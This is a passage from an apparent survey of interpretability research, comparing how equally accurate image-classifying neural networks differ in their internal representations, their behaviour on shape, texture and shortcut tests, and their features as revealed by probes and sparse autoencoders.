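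That would be remarkable, because D'Amour's ResNet-50s reached only a third of their maximum disagreement, while these networks would have reached 94% of theirs. One would also expect some badly written digits to fool both networks. Mutlu measured accuracy on the full test set but doesn't state which pictures the disagreement figure covers. If it comes from a sample of 2,000, as the CKA scores do, the limit of 2.91% doesn't apply to it. The figure is good evidence that the networks differ, but it isn't enough to conclude that they make almost entirely different mistakes.

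Mutlu also doesn't report a baseline score for pairs of networks that learned the tasks in the same order and differed only in their random seed or the order of the pictures. If such pairs also score about 0.14, task order matters no more than those other differences. The networks' layers differed even though their accuracy matched, but without the baseline the cause is uncertain. The study is a preprint by one author, and it covers one small design and one easy data set.

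### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs match much more completely. Each network draws a single picture, rather than classifying images, by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour.

One of the two networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. They chose their favourites from a set of 15, and the program made mutated copies of the networks that had produced them. Over many generations, visitors bred a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues kept the design of the skull network but replaced its weights with random ones. They then trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, to reproduce the picture, and the resulting skull looks identical to the original.

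The hidden units of the two networks look very different. Because the only inputs are pixel positions, a picture can show everything a unit does. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, whereas the trained network's units form a disorderly patchwork and the two halves become symmetric only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can alter the height of the mouth or close one of the skull's eyes, but every such change in the trained network just distorts the picture.

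Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because information about one thing, such as the symmetry of the face, is split into separate pieces, and entangled, because parts that should be independent interfere with one another. A bad choice of basis, such as a rotated one, could make an orderly representation look messy, so they looked at the main directions of variation instead of single units, changed many weights at once in random directions, and still found the disorder.

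The previous section lacked an example of an accurate network with almost no recognisable parts in any layer. The trained skull network comes close, but it draws one picture and has no convolutional layers. It also took its design from the bred network, whose structure and weights had developed together step by step, so the comparison may have put gradient descent at a disadvantage. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models have the same problem.

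The experiment shows that two networks can differ greatly internally even when no one could tell them apart from their pictures, and that anyone can see the differences by inspecting their units.

### What training accuracy conceals

So far "accuracy" has meant accuracy on new pictures. Accuracy on the training pictures reveals even less. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues gave the pictures in a training set random labels, so a picture of a truck was as likely to be labeled "frog" as "truck". Standard CNNs still learned to reproduce the labels perfectly, but on new pictures they could do no better than guess.

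Random labels can't be predicted from the pictures, so a network that fits them has to store them in its weights. CIFAR-10, one of the collections the researchers used, has 50,000 training pictures, so storing their labels at 3.32 bits each takes about 166,000 bits. A network trained on the true labels can reach the same training accuracy by learning what trucks and frogs look like. Testing both networks on new pictures tells them apart, so the other comparisons here use test accuracy.

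Networks with good test accuracy can also differ in how much they depend on the exact values of their weights. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained small fully connected networks to tell the digit 0 from 7, which is easy, or 7 from 9, which is harder. Both kinds were accurate, but when the researchers replaced every weight with 1 or −1 according to its sign, the networks for the easy task remained quite accurate, while those for the hard task fell to chance. Test accuracy did not reveal this difference, although the networks aren't a matched pair because they had learned different tasks.

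### The evidence that networks converge

Other experiments have found that separately trained networks have a lot in common. In *Convergent learning*, Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues (2015) matched units in different networks by how strongly their activations correlated. Some units had close counterparts in every network, while others had none. Groups of units often spanned the same low-dimensional subspace in different networks, even when the individual units did not match.

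In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi tested whether layers are interchangeable by joining the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another and training only a simple linear layer between them. This method, called stitching, worked well for early layers and less well for later ones. In *Revisiting model stitching to compare neural representations* (2021), Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak found that good networks with the same design could be stitched with little loss of accuracy, even when one had learned from labels and the other without them.

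Stitching is a more practical test than CKA because it checks whether one network can use another's representation. The joining layer can undo a rotation or a rescaling, but it may also hide a difference. Suppose one network recognises lipstick from the mouth and another from the rest of the face. If the two cues nearly always occur together, the joining layer could map the second network's cue onto the features the first network uses for the mouth, and accuracy would stay high. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that stitching and CKA can diverge significantly once both account for the differences between pictures that a network ignores.

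Convergence is clearest near the output. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho (2020) described "neural collapse", a pattern that appears when training continues after a classifier has learned its training pictures almost perfectly. In the last hidden layer, all the training pictures of a class gather around one point, and the points for the different classes move as far apart as possible. With K classes, any two of these points form an angle at their common centre whose cosine is −1/(K − 1). For ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees.

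Ten points arranged like this span nine dimensions, the same number of directions a ten-label classifier needs to make its decisions. Kornblith and colleagues found something similar when they compared two CNNs trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. The last hidden layer had 64 units, but the space the two networks shared there had about ten dimensions.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

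In their Platonic representation hypothesis, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that models become more alike as they grow and improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text, because all of them are learning about the same world.

A common test compares two models by their nearest neighbours. For each picture, it finds the ten closest pictures in each model's representation and counts how many appear on both lists. If three do, the score for that picture is 0.3. The test can include a language model by giving it captions instead of pictures. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends this kind of comparison to models that predict the effects of actions.

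In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) studied models of electrical brain activity, using recordings from six people watching a television series. Models were more like one another when known features of the signal were easier to decode from them, as the hypothesis predicts, but similarity didn't consistently increase with model size. The better models were also more like language models in their overall arrangement, but not consistently more like vision models. The nearest-neighbour comparison showed no consistent trend for either.

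How similar two networks appear also depends on the pictures used to compare them. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) examined whether models that are similar on one collection of pictures are also similar on others. This depended more on what the models had been trained to do than on their design or size. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) points out that the evidence for convergence comes from averages over many pictures, while models may converge on some individual pictures and diverge on others.

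### How both sets of findings can hold

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers used different standards. Kornblith tested only whether a layer resembles its counterpart more than it resembles any other layer, while Mutlu measured how far the resemblance falls short of perfect. Two layers with a CKA of 0.86 can pass Kornblith's test and still have a history score of 0.14.

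Two networks can also represent the same directions in activation space without having matching units. Suppose one network has a lamp unit and a bed unit, while another has two units that each respond to a different mixture of lamps and beds. CKA and stitching may find no difference between the networks, but only the first has a unit that specifically detects lamps. A ReLU makes such mixtures less likely, but Yixuan Li's team found both shared subspaces and unmatched units in real networks.

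Training also constrains some parts of a representation more than others. Equally accurate networks should separate the classes similarly in the last layer, but they can differ much more in the remaining directions and in their response to pictures unlike those they trained on. D'Amour's ResNet-50s fit this pattern, since their predictions agreed on 84% of ImageNet pictures but only 49% of ObjectNet pictures.

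Someone who has catalogued the units of one CNN will therefore probably find many of the same distinctions in a second network trained in the same way, especially those that the labels depend on. They still have to examine the second network to learn which units represent those distinctions and what else those units respond to.

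## Behavioural tests that go beyond accuracy

An ordinary photograph of a cat shows the cat's outline, its fur and perhaps a sofa. A network could label the picture correctly from any of these, so we can't tell from a correct label which one it used. To find out from the outputs alone, researchers make pictures in which the cues match different labels, or remove one cue and check whether the network still gets the answer right.

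### Shape against texture

Style transfer edits a picture by keeping its contours and replacing its surface patterns with those of another picture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used it to make 1,280 cue-conflict pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four networks sorted them into 16 categories. The researchers used only source pictures that all four networks had classified correctly, so a network couldn't favour the texture just because it had never recognised the object.

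Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, they computed the share that matched the shape. If a network's answers match the shape for 15 pictures out of 100, the texture for 45 and neither for 40, its shape share is 15/60, or 25%.

| | Shape share | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | not tested |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 22.1% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised ImageNet | 81% | 60.2% |

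The other three networks trained on ImageNet had shape shares between 17% and 43%. For the stylised version, the researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A network of the same design, trained on these pictures, learned to use shape, so the preference for texture came from the training pictures, not from convolution itself.

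The two ResNet-50s in the table differ by 16 points on ordinary pictures, so they aren't matched in accuracy. But a third, trained on both collections and then on ImageNet alone, reached 76.7%, slightly more than the standard network, so training on stylised pictures didn't have to reduce accuracy.

### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the cue-conflict pictures favour texture. Style transfer also copies colour and bits of outline from the texture picture and spreads them over the background as well as the object. The experiment may have biased people towards shape, because they answered by clicking on icons that resembled silhouettes.

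Their own test weakens one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They took 50 pictures from each of the 16 categories. To disrupt the global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares, and for local shape they used a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced the texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed the colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people and 12 models classified the results. The table gives the percentage of their original accuracy that the people and models kept.

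| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP (a transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture and similar accuracy on the original images (95.4% and 93.1%), but one keeps more than twice as much of its accuracy when local shape is disrupted.

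### Why the two designs disagree

Suppose a network gives a label two points if the texture fits and one point if the shape fits. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets two points and "cat" gets one, so the network always outputs "elephant" and its shape share is zero. If we smooth away the fur in an ordinary picture of a cat, "cat" still gets one point and every other label gets none. The network therefore classifies the picture correctly, so the suppression test shows no dependence on texture. The results differ because the conflict test measures which cue prevails when the two disagree, while the suppression test measures which cue the network needs to classify correctly.

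People show the same divergence. When their answer to a cue-conflict image matched either cue, they chose the shape 96% of the time, but shuffling a 3 × 3 grid of image patches hardly affected their performance.

The researchers also define texture and shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues count any region with uniform statistics as a texture, so a picture filled with bottles is a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues would call the outline of each bottle a local shape. A network that detects small pieces of outline could therefore be classified as texture-biased in one study and shape-reliant in the other.

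The suppression also did not remove equal amounts of each cue. Burgert and colleagues measured that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture signal, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape signal. This difference may explain part of the larger drop for local shape. The results are good evidence that a standard ResNet-50 can work with much less texture, but weaker evidence that it relies more on shape.

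Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the shape share itself. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same 80% share as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When they let CNNs choose from all the ImageNet labels, the top answer matched the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. The other three-quarters of the answers matched neither, so the calculation would leave them out.

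They built a new collection that presents shapes and textures in purer form, and scored networks by how high the correct label ranked. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this collection, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. But the shapes come from ten classes, such as clocks and hourglasses, and the textures from ten others, such as strawberries and brain coral, so the 0.49 depends on how easy the chosen classes are to recognise. It can't be used to predict which cue the network would follow when the two conflict.

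Recent work makes texture bias look even less like a general property of vision models. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of transformers trained on very large image collections. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that most of the transformers it covers can separate an object from its background by shape, and that randomising the textures did not impair this ability in several of them.

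### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network can classify ImageNet pictures without information about how their parts fit together. They modified ResNet-50 by shrinking many of its 3 × 3 filters to 1 × 1, so that each number in its last convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the picture. The modified network, called a BagNet, scores every label for each patch and averages the scores. The average doesn't depend on where the patches are, so five loose wheels would give the network more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

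The BagNet's five highest scores included the correct label for 80.5% of pictures with patches of 17 × 17 pixels, about as often as AlexNet's, and for 87.6% with patches of 33 × 33 pixels. An ordinary ResNet-50, which can use the whole picture, reached 92.9%. So even a high score on ImageNet doesn't show that a network assembles parts into objects.

Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary CNNs work like BagNets by masking patches of a picture one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects add up exactly to the joint effect if the patches are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16, an older CNN, for patches more than 30 pixels apart. But deeper and more accurate networks combined distant parts of the picture more.

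ResNet-50's steep drop in the shuffling test is compatible with a network that, like a BagNet, uses only small patches. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 6 × 6 grid has squares about 37 pixels wide. A 33-pixel patch fits inside such a square in only 5 × 5 of 37 × 37 possible positions, or less than 2%, so shuffling breaks up nearly all the patches that the larger BagNet uses.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the test set but isn't what the task was meant to measure. Brendel and Bethge found one by looking at the patches that gave their BagNets the most evidence for "tench", a large fish. Many of these patches showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers often pose holding their catch. The test photographs include the same poses, so the shortcut raises accuracy.

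Shortcuts matter more in medicine. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists several that researchers have documented, including surgeons' skin markings in photographs of moles and chest drains in X-rays. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat conditions such as a collapsed lung, so its presence shows that a doctor has already made a diagnosis. Suppose a test set has 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 80 of them with a drain, and 100 X-rays of healthy lungs without one. A network that detects only drains would classify 180 of the 200 correctly (90%) but miss all 20 untreated patients. Computing the accuracy separately for X-rays without a drain would expose this, but only if someone had thought of drains as a possible cue.

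More recent models are also at risk. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes a test of 20 large models for tissue images from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped images more strongly by centre than by biology. The review warns that identifying the centre from a representation doesn't prove that the model uses that information for diagnosis. Stronger evidence came from varying the correlation between centre and label, which linked access to such technical cues with errors.

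### Patterns that people can't see

The cues so far are visible once someone points them out. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks also use patterns that people can't see. They started from adversarial examples, pictures with changes too slight for people to notice that nevertheless make a network give the wrong label. Their experiment had four steps:

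1. Take a training picture, for example of a dog, and choose a target label, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly until a trained network labels the picture "cat".
3. Store the picture, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on a whole collection of such pictures and test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

The labels in this collection look wrong to a person. Yet when the researchers chose the target labels at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Guessing gives 10%, and a network trained on the original pictures got 95.3%.

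In their terms, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the correct label, and *robust* if it remains useful after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. For two classes labelled 1 and −1, suppose the average product of the label and the feature's value is 0.5. If an attacker can lower this product by 0.8 in every picture, the average falls to −0.3. The feature is useful but not robust, because the attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong class.

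The small changes might also have added faint traces of visible cat features, which could account for some of the 63.3%. A variant of the experiment rules this out by assigning target labels according to a fixed pattern, so that every dog, for example, became a "cat". A network that learned the visible features would then label real dogs as cats and do badly on the test. The new network still got 43.7%, which is stronger evidence even though the score is lower.

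*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, networks should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

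Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. This goes further than their results. The experiment shows that the patterns are enough for fairly good accuracy, but not how much of the original network's 95.3% depends on them. People may also come to understand a pattern they can't see in a photograph, as they have with ultraviolet markings on flowers.

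### Do two systems miss the same pictures?

Another way to get more from the outputs is to compare mistakes picture by picture. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure *error consistency* with Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement beyond chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of pictures that both systems get right or both get wrong. The term c_exp is the share we would expect if their mistakes were independent. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, it is

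c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

For two networks with 95% accuracy, c_exp is 0.9025 + 0.0025, or 90.5%, so they would both be right or both be wrong on about nine pictures in ten even if their mistakes were independent. On 10,000 test pictures, each makes 500 mistakes, and κ depends on how many of these they share.

| Shared mistakes | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | −0.05 |
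| 25 | 90.5% | 0 |
| 250 | 95.0% | 0.47 |
| 500 | 100% | 1 |

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ in terms of copying when systems have equal accuracy. A κ of 0.47 is what we would see if one network copied 47% of its hits and misses from the other and produced the rest independently.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared 16 CNNs with people, using κ to measure consistency. The CNNs were more consistent with one another than people were, but their consistency with people was close to zero on line drawings and cue-conflict pictures. The ResNet-50s in the previous section, which gave different labels to 16% of ImageNet pictures, must also have had a κ of at least 0.56 with one another.

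Unequal accuracy limits κ. If one system is right 95% of the time and another 80%, κ can't exceed 0.35, even if the less accurate one also makes every mistake the other makes. Estimates of κ are also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval around a true value of 0.5 is about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed two popular benchmarks, the gap between people and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

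Recent models come closer to people. In *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted pictures for models trained on web-scale data, models' κ with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on silhouettes, and 34 were more accurate than people. Only four of those 34 were as consistent with people as people are with one another, and the median for the other 30 was 78% of that level. The test had just 80 silhouettes, so the ranking of individual models deserves little weight, but greater accuracy often came without human-like mistakes.

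### Same outputs, different computation

Even a κ of 1 wouldn't show that two systems work in the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort any list into the same order by different steps. Inconsistent mistakes are evidence of different strategies, but consistent mistakes may come from the same strategy or different ones.

The rotated AlexNet, for example, would have the same shape share as the original, fall for the same shortcuts and make the same mistakes. Behavioural tests can establish that the outputs depend on texture or on a chest drain, but not which units carry the information or how later layers use it. (Recovering the weights from the outputs, where it is possible at all, takes far more precise queries than these.)

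The conclusions also hold only for the kinds of input tested. A network's response to a cat with elephant skin doesn't show how it will classify a line drawing of a cat. Colour matters little in the photographs Burgert and colleagues used, but a great deal in most of their medical datasets.

### Metamers

One kind of test uses model metamers to combine people's behaviour with access to a network's layers. A model metamer is an artificial picture that produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as a natural picture. To make one, researchers typically start from noise and adjust the pixels until the activations match. The later layers then receive nearly the same input for both pictures, so the network gives them the same label.

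The edge filter [1, −1] from the opening section has simple metamers. The rows 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 both produce 0, 0.5, 0, because the filter responds only to differences between neighbours. A person would see the same edge in both rows but would also see that the second row is brighter.

Metamers of deep layers are much harder to recognise. Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023), whose experiments *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises, asked people to sort metamers from more than a dozen networks into 16 categories. People could still recognise some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than guess. Training the networks on adversarial examples improved recognition more than any other method the researchers tried, but it did not make the metamers fully recognisable.

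Ilyas and colleagues had found something similar when they altered one picture until a network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to a second picture. With a standard network, the altered picture still looked more like the original than like the second picture.

A metamer that people can't recognise shows that the layer has discarded differences that matter to people. The search finds only one of many possible matches, so others might not look like noise. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a different search, for pictures further from the original. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these pictures far more often than they recognised metamers.

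*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) also found that late-layer metamers of single networks were unrecognisable, but that images that matched several CNNs at once could look natural. This suggests that metamers look strange partly because of quirks in each network, as one would expect if equally accurate networks differ internally. But matching several networks also constrains the pixels more, which might make an image more recognisable even without such quirks.

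## Observing units and directions inside the network

Researchers who have a network's weights can look for what activates a unit. The simplest way is to run a large collection of pictures through the network and see which activate the unit most. If the top nine all show dogs' heads, a reasonable first guess is that the unit responds to dogs' heads. But the pictures may also share collars or grass, so it helps to know which pixels produced the activation.

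Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a method for this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Their deconvolutional network traces an activation back through the layers to the pixels. We can follow it with the edge filter [1, −1] from the opening section, which turned the row 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 1, 0, 0 after ReLU and pooling. Tracing the 1 back takes three operations:

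1. Undo the pooling by returning the 1 to its original position, which the program recorded on the way up. This gives 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.
2. Replace any negative numbers with zero.
3. Run the filter in reverse, by multiplying its weights by the activation and adding the results to the pixels it covered. This gives 0, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

The result is a bright pixel followed by a dark one where white turned to black. In a deep network, the program repeats the three operations for each layer. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and other combinations of edges in the second layer of their network, and parts such as dogs' faces in higher layers.

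Both methods concentrate on the strongest activations. If a unit responds strongly to cats and half as strongly to car wheels, the nine pictures that activate it most may all show cats.

### Feature visualisation

Instead of searching a collection, researchers can compute a picture that activates the unit. They start from random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat. This is gradient ascent, the same procedure as training except that it adjusts the picture and leaves the weights alone. It looks for the picture x that maximises

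a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, often averaged over its whole map. R(x) is a regulariser that penalises unnatural-looking pictures, and λ sets its strength.

For the edge filter, suppose the picture is a row of eight pixels with values between 0 and 1. The average activation after ReLU is highest for 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which contains four white-to-black edges. The visualisation would therefore show stripes, and a viewer might mistake the unit for a stripe detector, although it responds just as strongly to a single edge.

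Without a regulariser, gradient ascent on a deep network tends to produce noisy patterns, much like the adversarial changes in the previous section. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels reduces this noise, as does shifting and rotating the picture slightly at each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Either way, the picture then reflects the regulariser as well as the unit. For example, if the activation is the difference d between two pixels and the penalty is d², then d − d² is highest at d = 0.5, even though the unit responds more strongly to a difference of 1. The penalty softens the edge, and a viewer can't tell that from the picture.

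### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of a frozen layer to test whether the layer contains a given concept. The probe's weights define a direction in the layer's activation space, so it can detect a concept that has no unit of its own. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used probes to measure how well each layer of a network predicts the class labels.

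A probe has to be trained, so it may learn the task itself instead of measuring what the network represents. A linear classifier on 1,440 numbers can fit almost any two-way labelling of up to 1,441 pictures, even a random one. Testing on new pictures exposes this memorisation, but a held-out test doesn't help when the same items appear in both training and test data, as words do in text.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for that case in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word an arbitrary label and also trained the probe to predict those labels. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe that scores 95% on real parts of speech and 90% on arbitrary ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95% isn't good evidence about the representation. For parts of speech, linear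 probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control-task check's assumption that a representation can't contain the answers to an arbitrary task. The paper's probe scored 74% on the control task, about 20 points below its score on the real one, although other evidence suggested that the probe was learning very little by itself. The same problem would arise in a CNN whose last layer gathers ten classes around ten well-separated points. A linear probe could read off any division of the classes into two groups, however arbitrary, so it would have low selectivity even though the layer contains the information.

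An untrained network is another useful baseline. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) could read one simple feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. So a successful probe doesn't show that training put the information there. It also doesn't show that later layers use the information.

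### Three features in two units

Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

Suppose that a layer has two units and that the task requires three features: lamps, waves and cats. A lamp activates unit 1, a wave activates unit 2, and a cat activates both. The next layer can recover the features with three ReLU units:

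- lamp = relu(u₁ − u₂)
- wave = relu(u₂ − u₁)
- cat = relu(u₁ + u₂ − 1)

| Picture contains | u₁, u₂ | Lamp | Wave | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lamp | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A wave | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A cat | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A lamp and a cat | 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A lamp and a wave | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scheme works perfectly for single objects but overstates the cat when a lamp is also present. It fails in the last row, where a lamp and a wave together are indistinguishable from a cat. Since lamps and waves seldom appear in the same photograph, the network can represent an extra feature with little loss of accuracy.

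The layer has one direction for each feature, but this structure can be hard to see when examining units one at a time, because one unit responds to both lamps and cats and another to both waves and cats. A ReLU favours giving each feature its own unit, as an earlier section explained. Superposition has the opposite effect when useful features outnumber units, which may be why some units match concepts well while others match none.

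### Sparse autoencoders

In the example we knew the three directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions without labels. It is a separate small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Given an activation vector x, it computes

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

The first line, the encoder, determines how strongly each of the m features is present. The second, the decoder, rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions d₁ to d_m, each multiplied by its strength. There are usually several times as many features as units. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise

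‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so that only a few of them explain each vector.

In the two-unit layer, a cat produces (1, 1). The autoencoder could rebuild this as one unit of "lamp" plus one of "wave", for a total strength of 2. If it has a third direction, (0.71, 0.71), it needs only a strength of 1.41. Reconstruction alone gives it no reason to learn the cat direction, but the penalty does. (The directions mustn't grow freely, because doubling a direction and halving its strength would lower the penalty without changing the result.)

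The penalty also weakens features. If a feature has a true strength of a, minimising (a − f)² + λf gives an estimated strength of f = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 1 shrinks to 0.8 and a strength of 0.1 becomes zero. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which studies autoencoders for vision models, identifies this suppression of weak features as a drawback of the original design. A later design, Top-k, keeps the k strongest features for each vector and sets the rest to zero. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* used Top-k to keep 38 features per vector from a list of up to 7,680.

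### The missing curve detectors

In 2020 Chris Olah's team catalogued the early units of InceptionV1, a CNN from 2014 also known as GoogLeNet. They found a family of curve detectors, each tuned to a particular orientation, but some orientations had no detector. They couldn't interpret some of the other units.

Gorton (2024, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet picture. In the layer with the curve detectors, the autoencoder had eight times as many features as the units it was trained on. Gorton measured how the features responded to artificial curves of many orientations and sizes. Some features closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to orientations that had no unit.

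The autoencoder also separated several mixed units. Olah's team had described one as a "double curve" detector because it responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split this unit into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger, as we would expect if the double curve were a product of superposition. However, a stronger penalty changes the whole decomposition, so the test isn't independent of the method.

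Gorton looked at pictures from ten levels of activation for each feature, from weak to strong, which guards against the problem with top-nine lists, that they show only the strongest activations. But Gorton presents selected examples and doesn't claim to have tested systematically how many features are interpretable.

InceptionV1 splits some layers into branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton first analysed one branch at a time. When Gorton trained an autoencoder on all the branches together, even the feature most concentrated on the curve branch had only about 80% of its weight there. Studying a single branch therefore misses many features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of features spread across layers.

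### Is there one correct list of features?

The new curve detectors are hard to interpret because orientation is continuous. If one unit prefers curves at 0 degrees and another at 45, a mixture of the two may respond most strongly at about 22 degrees. An autoencoder with more features could find detectors for still more orientations. Gorton's result is good evidence that the layer represents curves between the units' preferred orientations, but we can't use it to determine how many curve detectors the network really has.

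In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) report that the features autoencoders learned from language models did not form a complete set of indivisible units. When they moved features between autoencoders of different sizes, they found that the smaller ones had missed information. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions that a first one had learned, and many of these broke down into combinations of other features. They suggest that researchers either look for other methods or choose the number of features that suits their purpose.

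It is an open question whether the same experiments would give this result in CNNs, but the question already comes up in Gorton's examples. A unit that responded to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. One could also describe the second as "boundary" plus "fur". Having several reasonable descriptions makes it harder to claim that a network has one correct set of parts, but the network may still have structure to describe.

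Recent work has applied sparse autoencoders to many vision models, mostly transformers. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) cites studies that recovered interpretable directions from the image half of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. Researchers still have to name the features, and the pictures that activate a feature most strongly may have several things in common. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) avoids relying on those pictures by giving the vision model a blank white image, switching on one feature, and asking a connected language model to describe the image.

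### Can people predict a unit's response?

A name for a unit may sound convincing and still be wrong. One test is whether the pictures researchers use to explain a unit help people predict what else will activate it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran such a test on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. As in the study of nine models mentioned earlier, participants saw reference pictures that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

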